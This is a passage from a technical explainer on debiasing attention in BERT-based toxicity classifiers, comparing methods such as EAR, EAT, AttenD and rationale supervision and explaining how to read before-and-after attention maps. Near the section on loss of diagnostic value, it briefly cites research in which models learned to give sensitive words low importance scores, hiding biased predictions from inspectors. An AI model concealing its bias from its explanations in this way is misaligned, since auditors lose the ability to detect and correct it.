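| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Narrowing the attention with β = 2 cuts the weight on "Muslim" by more than half, because nearly all the attention goes to the sink. Widening it raises that weight slightly. Critics of the classifier want less weight on such words, and in a head like this one, narrowing achieves that even though it lowers the entropy. Repeating the rescaling with the special tokens held at their original weights would show whether sinks explain the results for RoBERTa.

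The example also shows why entropy is a weak test of the common diagnosis. Correcting too much attention on "Muslim" and correcting attention that is too narrow can require opposite changes, so EAR's success or failure does not show whether the classifier attends too much to that word.

### Penalizing attention to identity terms

Wang and colleagues tested the diagnosis more directly by penalizing the attribution scores of identity terms during training:

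L = L_task + α L_debias

Here L_debias is the average sensitive-token reliance of the identity terms in a text. When the attribution method is attention, L_debias penalizes the attention those terms receive. The researchers also penalized gradient and occlusion scores in the same way. For each penalty, they tried several strengths and chose the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on validation data.

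The penalties on attention and attention flow worked well for BERT. Across the attribution methods, training with a penalty consistently narrowed the gap in false negative rates for race, gender and religion. It also lowered individual unfairness for race, and most methods lost little or no accuracy. Wang and colleagues count the attention-based penalties and one based on input × gradient among those with the best overall balance.

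They chart these results and give exact figures only for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. One version of that penalty cut the gap in false negative rates between Black and white people from 8.85 percentage points to 2.14, and individual unfairness from 3.64 to 2.98. Accuracy dropped by at most one point. But the gap in false positive rates rose from 1.04 to 3.34, even though the researchers had selected that model for a small gap. The figures for attention may differ, but here too the penalty reduced the disparity in missed abuse and not the disparity in text wrongly flagged as abusive.

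Dimanov and colleagues (2020) had found that such penalties could hurt both performance and fairness. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning, since the earlier study chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy alone. If they are right, a developer who penalizes attention also needs to measure fairness on separate data to find a strength that helps.

This experiment supports the diagnosis more than the other training experiments do, because the penalty targets the identity terms and the predictions improved. It would be more convincing with a control that penalizes attention to matched neutral words. If a penalty on "retired" or "tall" reduced bias by a similar amount, the benefit would come from regularization in general. The success of gradient and occlusion penalties also suggests that bias falls when the identity terms have less influence on predictions, and that lowering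 attention is one way to reduce that influence. The attention weights of a model trained with an attention penalty may no longer be a good indicator of that influence.

Combining a penalty with changes to the data reduced individual unfairness the most. Average individual unfairness for race was 0.55 points with counterfactual data augmentation alone, 1.47 with an input × gradient penalty alone, and 0.001 with both. The combined model's predictions hardly changed when the racial terms did, but this does not establish how its error rates differ between groups.

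### Giving every group the same attention

Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Pretrained Text Encoders by Paying Attention to Paying Attention*, attribute bias to unequal attention rather than excessive attention. They look for stereotypes in BERT before fine-tuning. To a sentence such as "The doctor asked the nurse a question", they append an artificial second sentence consisting of "he" and "she". In one head, "doctor" attended far more to "he" than to "she", and in another, "nurse" attended to "she".

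To measure this bias, they record how much attention each word in the sentence gives to "he", do the same for "she", and compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists. A value of 1 means the two words attract attention in the same pattern. The measure misses differences in amount, so the correlation would still be 1 if every word gave "he" exactly twice as much attention as "she".

Their debiasing method, AttenD, does correct the amounts. It trains BERT with the loss

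L = L_distil + λ L_equ

where L_equ adds up the squared differences between the attention that the words give to the first group and to each of the others. L_distil adds up the squared differences between the new and the original attention among the sentence's own words, so that BERT keeps what it has learned about language. In 80% of training steps, Gaci and colleagues append random words instead of group words and have BERT copy its original attention. Otherwise it might learn to spread its attention evenly over any second sentence.

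After this training, the average correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.94. The researchers then fine-tuned both versions of BERT to detect hate speech.

| Model | Accuracy | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.783 | 0.698 | 0.800 | 0.379 |
| BERT after AttenD | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.793 | 0.726 |

*Results of Gaci and colleagues, combined over the groups with a power mean (p = −5).*

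The jump in the BNSP AUC shows that BERT became better at detecting abuse of the groups, but the BPSN AUC, which reflects false accusations, did not improve. Part of the jump may come from a single group, because the lowest AUC has the most influence on this mean. With ten groups, nine AUCs of 0.90 and one of 0.24 would give a combined value of 0.38. In a variant of AttenD that shuffled the order of the group words, one group's AUC was 0, which made the combined value collapse.

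The study also contains evidence against treating unequal attention as the source of bias. Counterfactual data augmentation made BERT's attention slightly less equal, with the correlation falling from 0.82 to 0.79, but it did nearly as well as AttenD on CrowS-Pairs. This test measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one, and a score of 50% means no preference. Ordinary BERT scored 60.5%, BERT with data augmentation 55.1% and BERT with AttenD 54.6%. Gaci and colleagues argue that the remaining inequality is hidden bias that may resurface in predictions. The figures also fit the simpler view that much of this inequality has little effect on what the model prefers.

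They also tested whether BERT draws unwarranted conclusions about gender, for example that a driver is a man. The score rose from 36.38 to 65.91, where 100 is ideal. However, an appendix gives 1.31 for what should be the same model, so this result deserves little weight.

### Training attention on human judgments

Attention might also cause bias by focusing on the wrong words, in which case people could teach the model which words to attend to. HateXplain, a dataset that Mathew and colleagues published in 2021, makes this possible. Annotators labelled posts from Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal, and marked the words that justified the label. These marked words are called rationales. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, training on rationales made models easier to interpret and reduced unintended bias against the targeted communities. Later researchers trained models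 to predict the label and the rationale together, or had a large language model write the rationales.

A smaller study found that the strength of this supervision matters. Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, trained BERT with the loss

L = L_pred + λ L_att

where L_att measures how far the last layer's [CLS] attention is from the annotators' average marks, and λ is the strength of the supervision.

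| λ | Accuracy | Agreement with marked words (F1) | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.669 | 0.445 | 0.814 | 0.764 | 0.790 |
| 1 | 0.686 | 0.554 | 0.788 | 0.705 | 0.799 |
| 100 | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.792 |

*Results of Mehra and colleagues.*

Stronger supervision made BERT slightly more accurate and its attention more plausible, but two of the three bias measures got worse. The study doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. The drop in subgroup AUC from 0.814 to 0.761 is at least consistent across the supervision strengths tested.

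The way attention is supervised may explain this. Annotators who justify the label "hateful" are likely to mark the name of the targeted group along with the insult. Normal posts have no rationale, so the attention loss doesn't apply to them. The model may therefore learn to attend to "Muslim" in hateful posts without learning what to attend to when the word is harmless.

Mehra and colleagues also tried a stricter target of only the words that every annotator had marked. At λ = 100, this raised the subgroup AUC from 0.761 to 0.796. A looser target of all the words that any annotator had marked reached 0.794, so strictness can't explain the whole gain. Masking the names of the targeted communities during training lowered the subgroup AUC to 0.730. The researchers suggest that without the name, a demand to get rid of Jews reads the same as a demand to get rid of mosquitoes, and the model learns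 to flag both.

Rationales are also expensive, and annotators often disagree about them. Feng, Lin and Ma (2023), in *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification*, get the attention targets from the model itself. They add as much random noise as possible to each word's vector without changing the prediction, and treat words that tolerate little noise as important. Then they retrain the model to attend to those words. This improved accuracy on tasks such as classifying reviews and questions, but it could be counterproductive in a biased toxicity classifier. If the classifier relies heavily on the word "Muslim", a little noise on that word will change the prediction, and the method will teach the model to attend to it more.

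### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement about EAR comes from the choice of measure. Wang and colleagues applied EAR to BERT and RoBERTa and found that it lowered individual unfairness in only 16.67% of cases on Civil Comments and 50% on Jigsaw. Counterfactual data augmentation lowered it in every case. Their tables also report gaps in error rates for the same classifiers, and the results on that measure are different. The next table counts the improvements among the twelve cases on Civil Comments.

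| Measure | Improved with EAR | Improved with data augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy between groups | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Individual unfairness | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

*Counted from the results of Wang and colleagues. In one of the two cases in which EAR lowered individual unfairness, the values are equal to two decimals.*

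EAR usually helped when measured by accuracy or missed abuse, but it nearly always failed when tested by swapping the identity term. Data augmentation has an advantage on swap tests because it trains the model on swapped texts. Attanasio and colleagues used AUCs on templates and Zayed and colleagues used parity under gender swaps, so their opposite conclusions about EAR do not necessarily contradict each other.

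The data also differ. Attanasio and colleagues trained on 4,000 to 5,100 texts per dataset, 45% to 88% of them hateful. Zayed and colleagues used datasets of 16,000 to 1.8 million texts, with 6% to 20% in the sexist or toxic class. A model overfits to single words more easily when it has few examples and most of them mention a group in an insult, so a penalty on narrow attention may correct more overfitting in small, skewed datasets. Training EAR on random samples of different sizes from one large dataset would test this explanation.

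Even allowing for these differences, narrow attention does not cause bias as a general rule. In one study that used a single measure and dataset, the fairest setting widened BERT's attention and narrowed RoBERTa's. Adjusting attention can still change a model's fairness. Rescaling it in a trained model changed the fairness of the predictions while all the learned parameters stayed the same, and penalizing attention to identity terms made BERT fairer on several measures.

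Excess attention to one word could still contribute to one classifier's bias, and an analyst can test this on the finished model with little computation. The analyst subtracts ln 2 ≈ 0.69 from the matching scores for "Muslim" in every head, after the division by √d. This halves the word's weight relative to the others, so a share of 0.375 falls to 0.23. The analyst then does the same for matched neutral words in the same slot. If harmless sentences about Muslims now score about the same as those about Christians, abusive sentences still score high, and the change to the neutral words has little effect, excess attention to "Muslim" probably contributes to that classifier's bias.

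## Comparing attention maps before and after debiasing

Some papers on debiasing show the same text twice, once with the original model's attention and once with the debiased model's. A lower weight on the group word in the second map does not necessarily mean that the model is less biased. The maps can differ because of the choice of example or random variation between training runs, and even a real fall in attention may leave the predictions as unfair as before.

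### Two published comparisons

In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) try to stop BERT from relying on shortcuts, words that tend to occur with a label in the training data without justifying it. They find the three words with the highest attribution scores in each training text, mask them in some texts, and train the model to give similar predictions with and without them. They illustrate the effect with a single pair of sentences, "Sweeney we are flying low" and "we are flying low to the ground". Before debiasing, the name "Sweeney" stands out in green, and afterwards more words are green and the colour is more even. Li and colleagues conclude that the model now attends to more of the text and relies less on the shortcut.

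The colours are described as attention weights, but the caption labels them attributions, which the paper computes with integrated gradients. The picture is also weak evidence that "Sweeney" misled the model. The original model chose the wrong label, with a probability of only 0.39, but both versions of the picture show contributions to the correct label. If green marks a positive contribution, as it usually does, "Sweeney" supported the correct label.

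Their accuracy figures are much better evidence. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.6% on HANS, a test set in which common shortcuts lead to wrong answers, and also rose on the other four test sets of this kind. It stayed at 84.5% on ordinary test data. None of these tests compares social groups, so they show that the model relies less on shortcuts, but not that it is fairer.

Zayed and colleagues list the most attended word in two comments from the Wikipedia data. In a comment asking Dan to fix a file with references to Wikipedia, BERT attended most to "Dan". This did not change after training with EAR, which penalizes narrow attention, but after EAT, which rescales attention in the trained model, the top word was "Wikipedia". In a comment asking Emilia to help complete an article, RoBERTa's top word changed from "Emilia" to "article" with EAT and stayed the same with EAR. The researchers conclude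 that EAT moves attention from gendered words to words more relevant to the task.

But neither "Wikipedia" nor "article" has much to do with toxicity, which the classifier is meant to detect. Both words may even be shortcuts themselves, since the harmless comments in this dataset tend to be about topics specific to Wikipedia. Zayed and colleagues give no toxicity scores for the two comments, so readers can't tell whether replacing "Emilia" with a man's name would have changed the prediction, before or after debiasing. Their evidence on fairness is the gain in demographic parity on template sentences, and the two comments don't strengthen it.

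Two examples can also agree by chance. If debiasing raised or lowered the attention on names with equal chance, that attention would fall in half of all comments, and two comments picked at random would both show a fall a quarter of the time. Someone who picks examples after looking through hundreds of maps will find a few that fit.

### Why the most attended word can change

In each head, EAT raises every attention weight to the power β and rescales the results to add up to 1. For any positive β, the larger of two weights stays larger, so EAT cannot move "Wikipedia" ahead of "Dan" if the head's inputs stay the same. A new top word must therefore come from later layers, whose inputs have changed, or from combining several heads.

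The table shows how averaging can do this without changing the inputs. The weights are invented, but β = 0.3 is the value Zayed and colleagues used for BERT on the Wikipedia data.

| | "Dan" | "Wikipedia" | "fix" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, original | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Head B, original | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| **Average, original** | **0.45** | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Head A, β = 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
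| Head B, β = 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| **Average, β = 0.3** | 0.34 | **0.37** | 0.29 |

Both heads rank the three words exactly as before, yet the top word in the average has changed from "Dan" to "Wikipedia".

For RoBERTa, the chosen β was 9, so a weight that was 1.5 times as large as the next one becomes 1.5⁹ ≈ 38 times as large. Each head then puts nearly all its attention on one word, and a word's average weight is roughly the share of heads in which it ranks first. "Article" could overtake "Emilia" by ranking first in more heads, even if "Emilia" had much larger weights in the others.

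Zayed and colleagues don't state which layers or heads their top words come from, so readers can't tell whether the new top words reflect a change in what the model computes from the comment or result only from averaging the attention weights.

### Circular evidence

If a debiasing method acts on attention directly, a changed map shows that the method ran, but it is not independent evidence that the predictions became fairer. A penalty on narrow attention should produce a more even map, and a penalty on attention to "Muslim" should reduce the weight on that word. Comparing the maps is still a useful check on the code, because an unchanged map would suggest a bug or a penalty that is too weak.

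In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators marked the words that justified a label, and added a loss that pulls one head's [CLS] attention towards the marked words. As they increased the loss's weight from 0 to 100, the correlation between that head's attention and the marks rose from −0.084 to 0.649. The subgroup AUC, which measures how well the model separates toxic from harmless posts about a group, stayed between 0.711 and 0.722, so by that measure the large change in the attention map barely affected the bias.

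Their before-and-after attention maps show head 7 of layer 8, the head they had trained, on a post that compares refugees to rabid foxes. Attention was scattered over neutral words before debiasing and fell on the comparison afterwards. The probability of the correct label, "hate speech", rose from 7% to 39%, but the model classified the post as "offensive" both times.

The model correctly classified another example, a friendly post containing a reclaimed racial slur, as harmless, even though the trained head gave 0.993 of its attention to the two pieces of the slur (0.665 and 0.328). Anyone who judged the model by this attention map would be alarmed.

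Eilertsen and colleagues also report that performance hardly depended on which head in layers 6 to 11 they trained. This makes sense if one head among 144 has little influence on the prediction, since the others can still supply the information the classifier needs. It also means that a developer can make one head's map look almost any way they like with little loss of accuracy.

Methods that don't act on attention avoid most of this circularity. If adding training texts with swapped identity terms lowers the attention on "gay", the method didn't directly impose that result, so it is a finding about the model, though only about its attention. The method of Li and colleagues is an intermediate case. It changes how much the predictions depend on certain words, but it picks those words by their attribution scores, so more even attribution scores are close to the training objective.

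Bias can also change while the map stays the same. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, trained image classifiers to recognise smiles, using photos in which smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie. Saliency maps, the image counterpart of word attributions, showed how much the classifiers used the necktie area. One debiasing method only adjusted the decision threshold. This changes which photos count as smiling, and therefore the error rates for people with and without neckties, but it left the saliency maps unchanged. A website could do the same with text by flagging comments about gay people only above a score of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Fewer comments would be wrongly flagged, but all 144 attention maps would stay the same.

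Sztukiewicz and colleagues found that, among the other methods they tested, those that moved saliency away from the necktie tended to reduce the gap in error rates. Two of these were designed only to remove the model's use of an image feature. This is stronger evidence than a pair of pictures because they measured the change over many images. But they had deliberately strengthened the correlation between neckties and smiling, and their maps came from attribution methods rather than attention weights.

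Their study also shows that judging maps by eye is unreliable. After one type of adversarial training, the averaged maps looked largely the same as before, but the saliency the researchers calculated within the necktie area had clearly fallen. This model also had the smallest gap in error rates.

### Comparing attention between models

A before-and-after figure compares two models, which is harder than comparing comments within one model. Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution scores could rank seven versions of BERT, the original and six debiased ones, from fairest to least fair. For each version, they averaged the identity terms' scores over a validation set of 200 or 500 comments. They compared this ranking with the versions' individual unfairness on separate test comments. They did the same for generative models with four prompts.

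As a baseline, they ranked the versions by each version's individual unfairness on the validation set. Some attribution methods did well in particular cases, such as gradient length for race and religion in BERT, but none matched the baseline consistently. The baseline was also the best at identifying the fairest version, and it ranked the four versions of the generative models perfectly. Its advantage is that it measures the same quantity on different comments, which is a good reason to use it, especially as many attribution methods take more computation than the swaps do.

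Attention can identify unfair predictions within a model but still fail to rank models by fairness, because retraining changes how much a given weight matters. Suppose the original BERT gives racial terms an average attention of 0.12 and has an average unfairness of 3.2 points, while a retrained version has 0.06 and 3.8 points. In each version, the comments with the most attention on the racial term may also have the most unfair predictions. But halving the attention doesn't necessarily halve the term's influence, because the retrained version has different value vectors and later layers. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that debiasing alters the model's behaviour and therefore its attribution scores.

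When the researchers tried to predict gaps in error rates instead of individual unfairness, neither the attribution scores nor the gaps measured directly on the validation set did better than chance. Small samples may explain this. With 50 toxic comments per group and a miss rate of about 50%, the difference in miss rate between two groups has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. For race, the gaps in miss rates among the seven versions of BERT ranged only from 8 to 18 points. A developer who wants to compare error rates before and after debiasing therefore needs far more labelled comments than a swap test does.

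### Loss of diagnostic value

Debiasing can also make attention less useful as evidence of bias in the debiased model. In the original BERT, attention to a racial term had a fairness correlation of 0.62, meaning that predictions tended to be less fair when the term received more attention. Wang and colleagues measured this correlation again in models they had trained with penalties on the attribution scores of racial terms. It dropped substantially for the attention-based methods, most of all in models trained with a penalty on attention itself. Occlusion and most methods based on the length of gradients remained reliable.

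Correlations also tend to be low when a model has little unfairness left to detect, but that can't fully explain the drop, because occlusion still identified the unfair predictions in the same models. A more likely reason is that the penalty pushed all the weights on racial terms close to zero. If they now range only from 0.01 to 0.02, small, irrelevant differences determine which comments rank highest, while information about race reaches [CLS] by other routes. Occlusion measures the effect on the output, so it captures the word's influence by any route.

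An auditor who used attention to choose which comments to test in the original model can't assume that the same ranking works after debiasing. Low attention may even be deliberate. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models learned to give sensitive words low importance scores, which hid their biased predictions from anyone who inspected the explanations.

### A procedure for comparing two models

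The analyst should choose the texts and the extraction rule before seeing any map from the debiased model. A few hundred texts are enough to start with. They should include both harmless and abusive texts, and none should have been used for training or for choosing the strength of a penalty. One reasonable rule is to average the [CLS] row over all heads and layers, remove the special tokens, and rescale the remaining weights. The analyst should also record the share of attention on the special tokens, because a debiasing method may shift attention to [SEP] without changing the rescaled weights on the words.

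Each method then needs several training runs with different random seeds. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final classification layer. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), the balanced accuracy of a large DeBERTa model on HateXplain stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, but its gap in error rates between religious groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Someone who trained one model before debiasing and one after could see a large improvement or deterioration in fairness from the seeds alone.

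Zhao and colleagues' results show the same problem with smaller differences. Their method's largest improvement over BERT was an average F1 of 0.595 compared with 0.581, over ten runs of each model, and both models had a standard deviation of about 0.020 across runs. If the scores are normally distributed, BERT would score higher about three times in ten when each model is run only once.

Original models should come from the same training code as the debiased ones. Eilertsen and colleagues list a subgroup AUC of 0.762 for ordinary BERT, taken from the original HateXplain paper, but their own models, including the one trained without attention supervision, scored only 0.711 to 0.722. The difference between the two groups' versions of BERT was thus several times as large as any effect of the supervision. Training several ordinary models also shows how much attention maps vary without debiasing.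 If the weight on "gay" differs by 0.10 between two ordinary models, a fall of 0.08 after debiasing means little. EAT needs no retraining, so each rescaled model can be compared with its own original, but it should still be tried on several originals.

The next step is to measure the bias itself on held-out texts, using at least one measure that the debiasing method did not train for. If the model was trained on swapped texts, the evaluation should check error rates and include identity terms in the swap test that were not in the training swaps. If the model was trained with an occlusion penalty, the evaluation should include a swap test.

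The analyst then compares the two models' swap effects and occlusion effects on the same texts. The separate scores matter as much as their difference. Suppose a harmless sentence originally scores 0.56 with "gay" and 0.15 with "straight". If debiasing changes these to 0.56 and 0.50, the swap effect falls from 0.41 to 0.06, but only because the classifier now wrongly flags the "straight" version too. Abusive sentences need the same check, because a model that no longer flags anything also has small swap effects.

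Attention comes last, and matched neutral words should serve as a control. If the weight on "gay" falls from 0.30 to 0.08 and the weight on words like "tall" and "retired" in the same slot falls from 0.28 to 0.09, the fall specific to "gay" is only

(0.30 − 0.08) − (0.28 − 0.09) = 0.03

The rest reflects a general change in how the model distributes its attention.

The analyst can adapt a statistical test that Sztukiewicz and colleagues used for image regions. They calculated how much average saliency within the region fell in each image, then tested whether the mean fall was greater than zero. For text, the analyst can measure the fall in attention to the identity term instead. The analyst must still report the size of the fall, because tiny changes can be statistically significant in a large sample. In 1,000 texts, a mean fall of 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a t-value of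 3.2, well beyond the usual threshold, but the change would be too small to notice on an attention map. The test also doesn't account for variation between training runs, so it can't replace the comparison across seeds.

### When attention and bias change differently

The next table shows the procedure applied to an invented classifier. Model A is the classifier after training with a penalty on attention to identity terms, and model B is the same classifier after training on swapped texts instead. The values are averages over harmless sentences and five training runs.

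| Measure | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to "gay" | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Attention to matched neutral words | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Toxicity score with "gay" | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Toxicity score with "straight" | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Swap effect | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Occlusion effect of "gay" | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Model A's swap effect has fallen by only 7%, although its attention to "gay" has fallen by 73%, enough to turn a dark square on the attention map pale. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would still flag the average sentence about gay people. If the swap effect has a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs, the 95% confidence interval for its fall of 0.03 goes from about −0.03 to 0.09, so there may have been no improvement. Attention to neutral words has fallen almost as much as attention to "gay", which suggests that the penalty made the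 model attend less to any word in that position.

Model A still gets information about "gay", perhaps through a neighbouring word or a longer value vector, but the developer can conclude that the debiasing failed without knowing how.

Model B's attention maps look the same before and after debiasing, yet the swap effect has nearly disappeared. This happened because the score with "gay" fell, not because the score with "straight" rose. The model still attends to the word but no longer treats it as a sign of toxicity. If it still flags abuse of gay people, it is the better classifier. Zhao and colleagues criticise methods that make a model ignore identity terms, because these terms can be essential for recognising abuse, and Model B keeps that information available.

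The four possible outcomes lead to different conclusions. "Falls" here means a drop larger than both the threshold the analyst set in advance and the usual difference between training runs.

| | Bias falls | Bias does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention to the identity term falls** | The debiasing worked on these texts. Lower attention may be part of the reason, but this needs a separate test. | The method changed the map and not the problem. The figure should not appear as evidence of debiasing. |
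| **Attention to the identity term does not fall** | The debiasing worked by another route, such as the value vectors, the final formula or the threshold. The unchanged map is no reason to doubt it. | The debiasing failed, or the test was too small to detect an improvement. There may also have been little bias to remove. |

The conclusion about bias is the same in both rows, so the attention map adds nothing to it. The map is useful only for explaining how the debiasing worked, and only when bias and attention have both fallen.

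A developer can test whether lower attention explains the improvement by restoring the old attention. With EAT, this only requires setting β back to 1, which restores the original model. With a retrained model, the developer can run both models on the same text and substitute the original model's attention weights into the new one. Suppose a harmless sentence scored 0.56 in the original model and 0.20 in the debiased one. If the score rises to 0.47 with the old weights, lower attention accounts for much of the improvement. If it rises only to 0.23, other changes account for nearly all of it. The result is only approximate, because the new model wasn't trained with those weights. Restoring the weights of neutral words alone would show how much this mismatch affects the score.

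### What to report with the figure

A reader can judge a before-and-after figure only if the paper states what it shows and how its example was chosen. The caption should give the layers, heads, direction of attention, treatment of special tokens and colour scale. Both maps must use the same scale, because otherwise a weight of 0.08 in one can look as dark as a weight of 0.30 in the other. The paper should also state whether the debiasing method acted on the attention shown in the figure, and whether the authors picked the text before or after they saw the maps. An average over all the test texts is better than any single example, but if the paper does show a single example, it should be chosen at random rather than because it is striking.

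The bias results should appear next to the maps, with the number of texts and training runs and the variation between runs. For model A, an adequate caption would read:

The debiasing method directly penalised attention from the [CLS] token to "gay" during training. In 400 harmless sentences chosen in advance, with five training runs per model, this attention fell from 0.30 to 0.08, averaged over all heads and layers and excluding special tokens. Attention to matched neutral words also fell, from 0.28 to 0.09. Replacing "gay" with "straight" changed the toxicity score by 0.41 before debiasing and by 0.38 after (95% confidence interval for the fall: −0.03 to 0.09).
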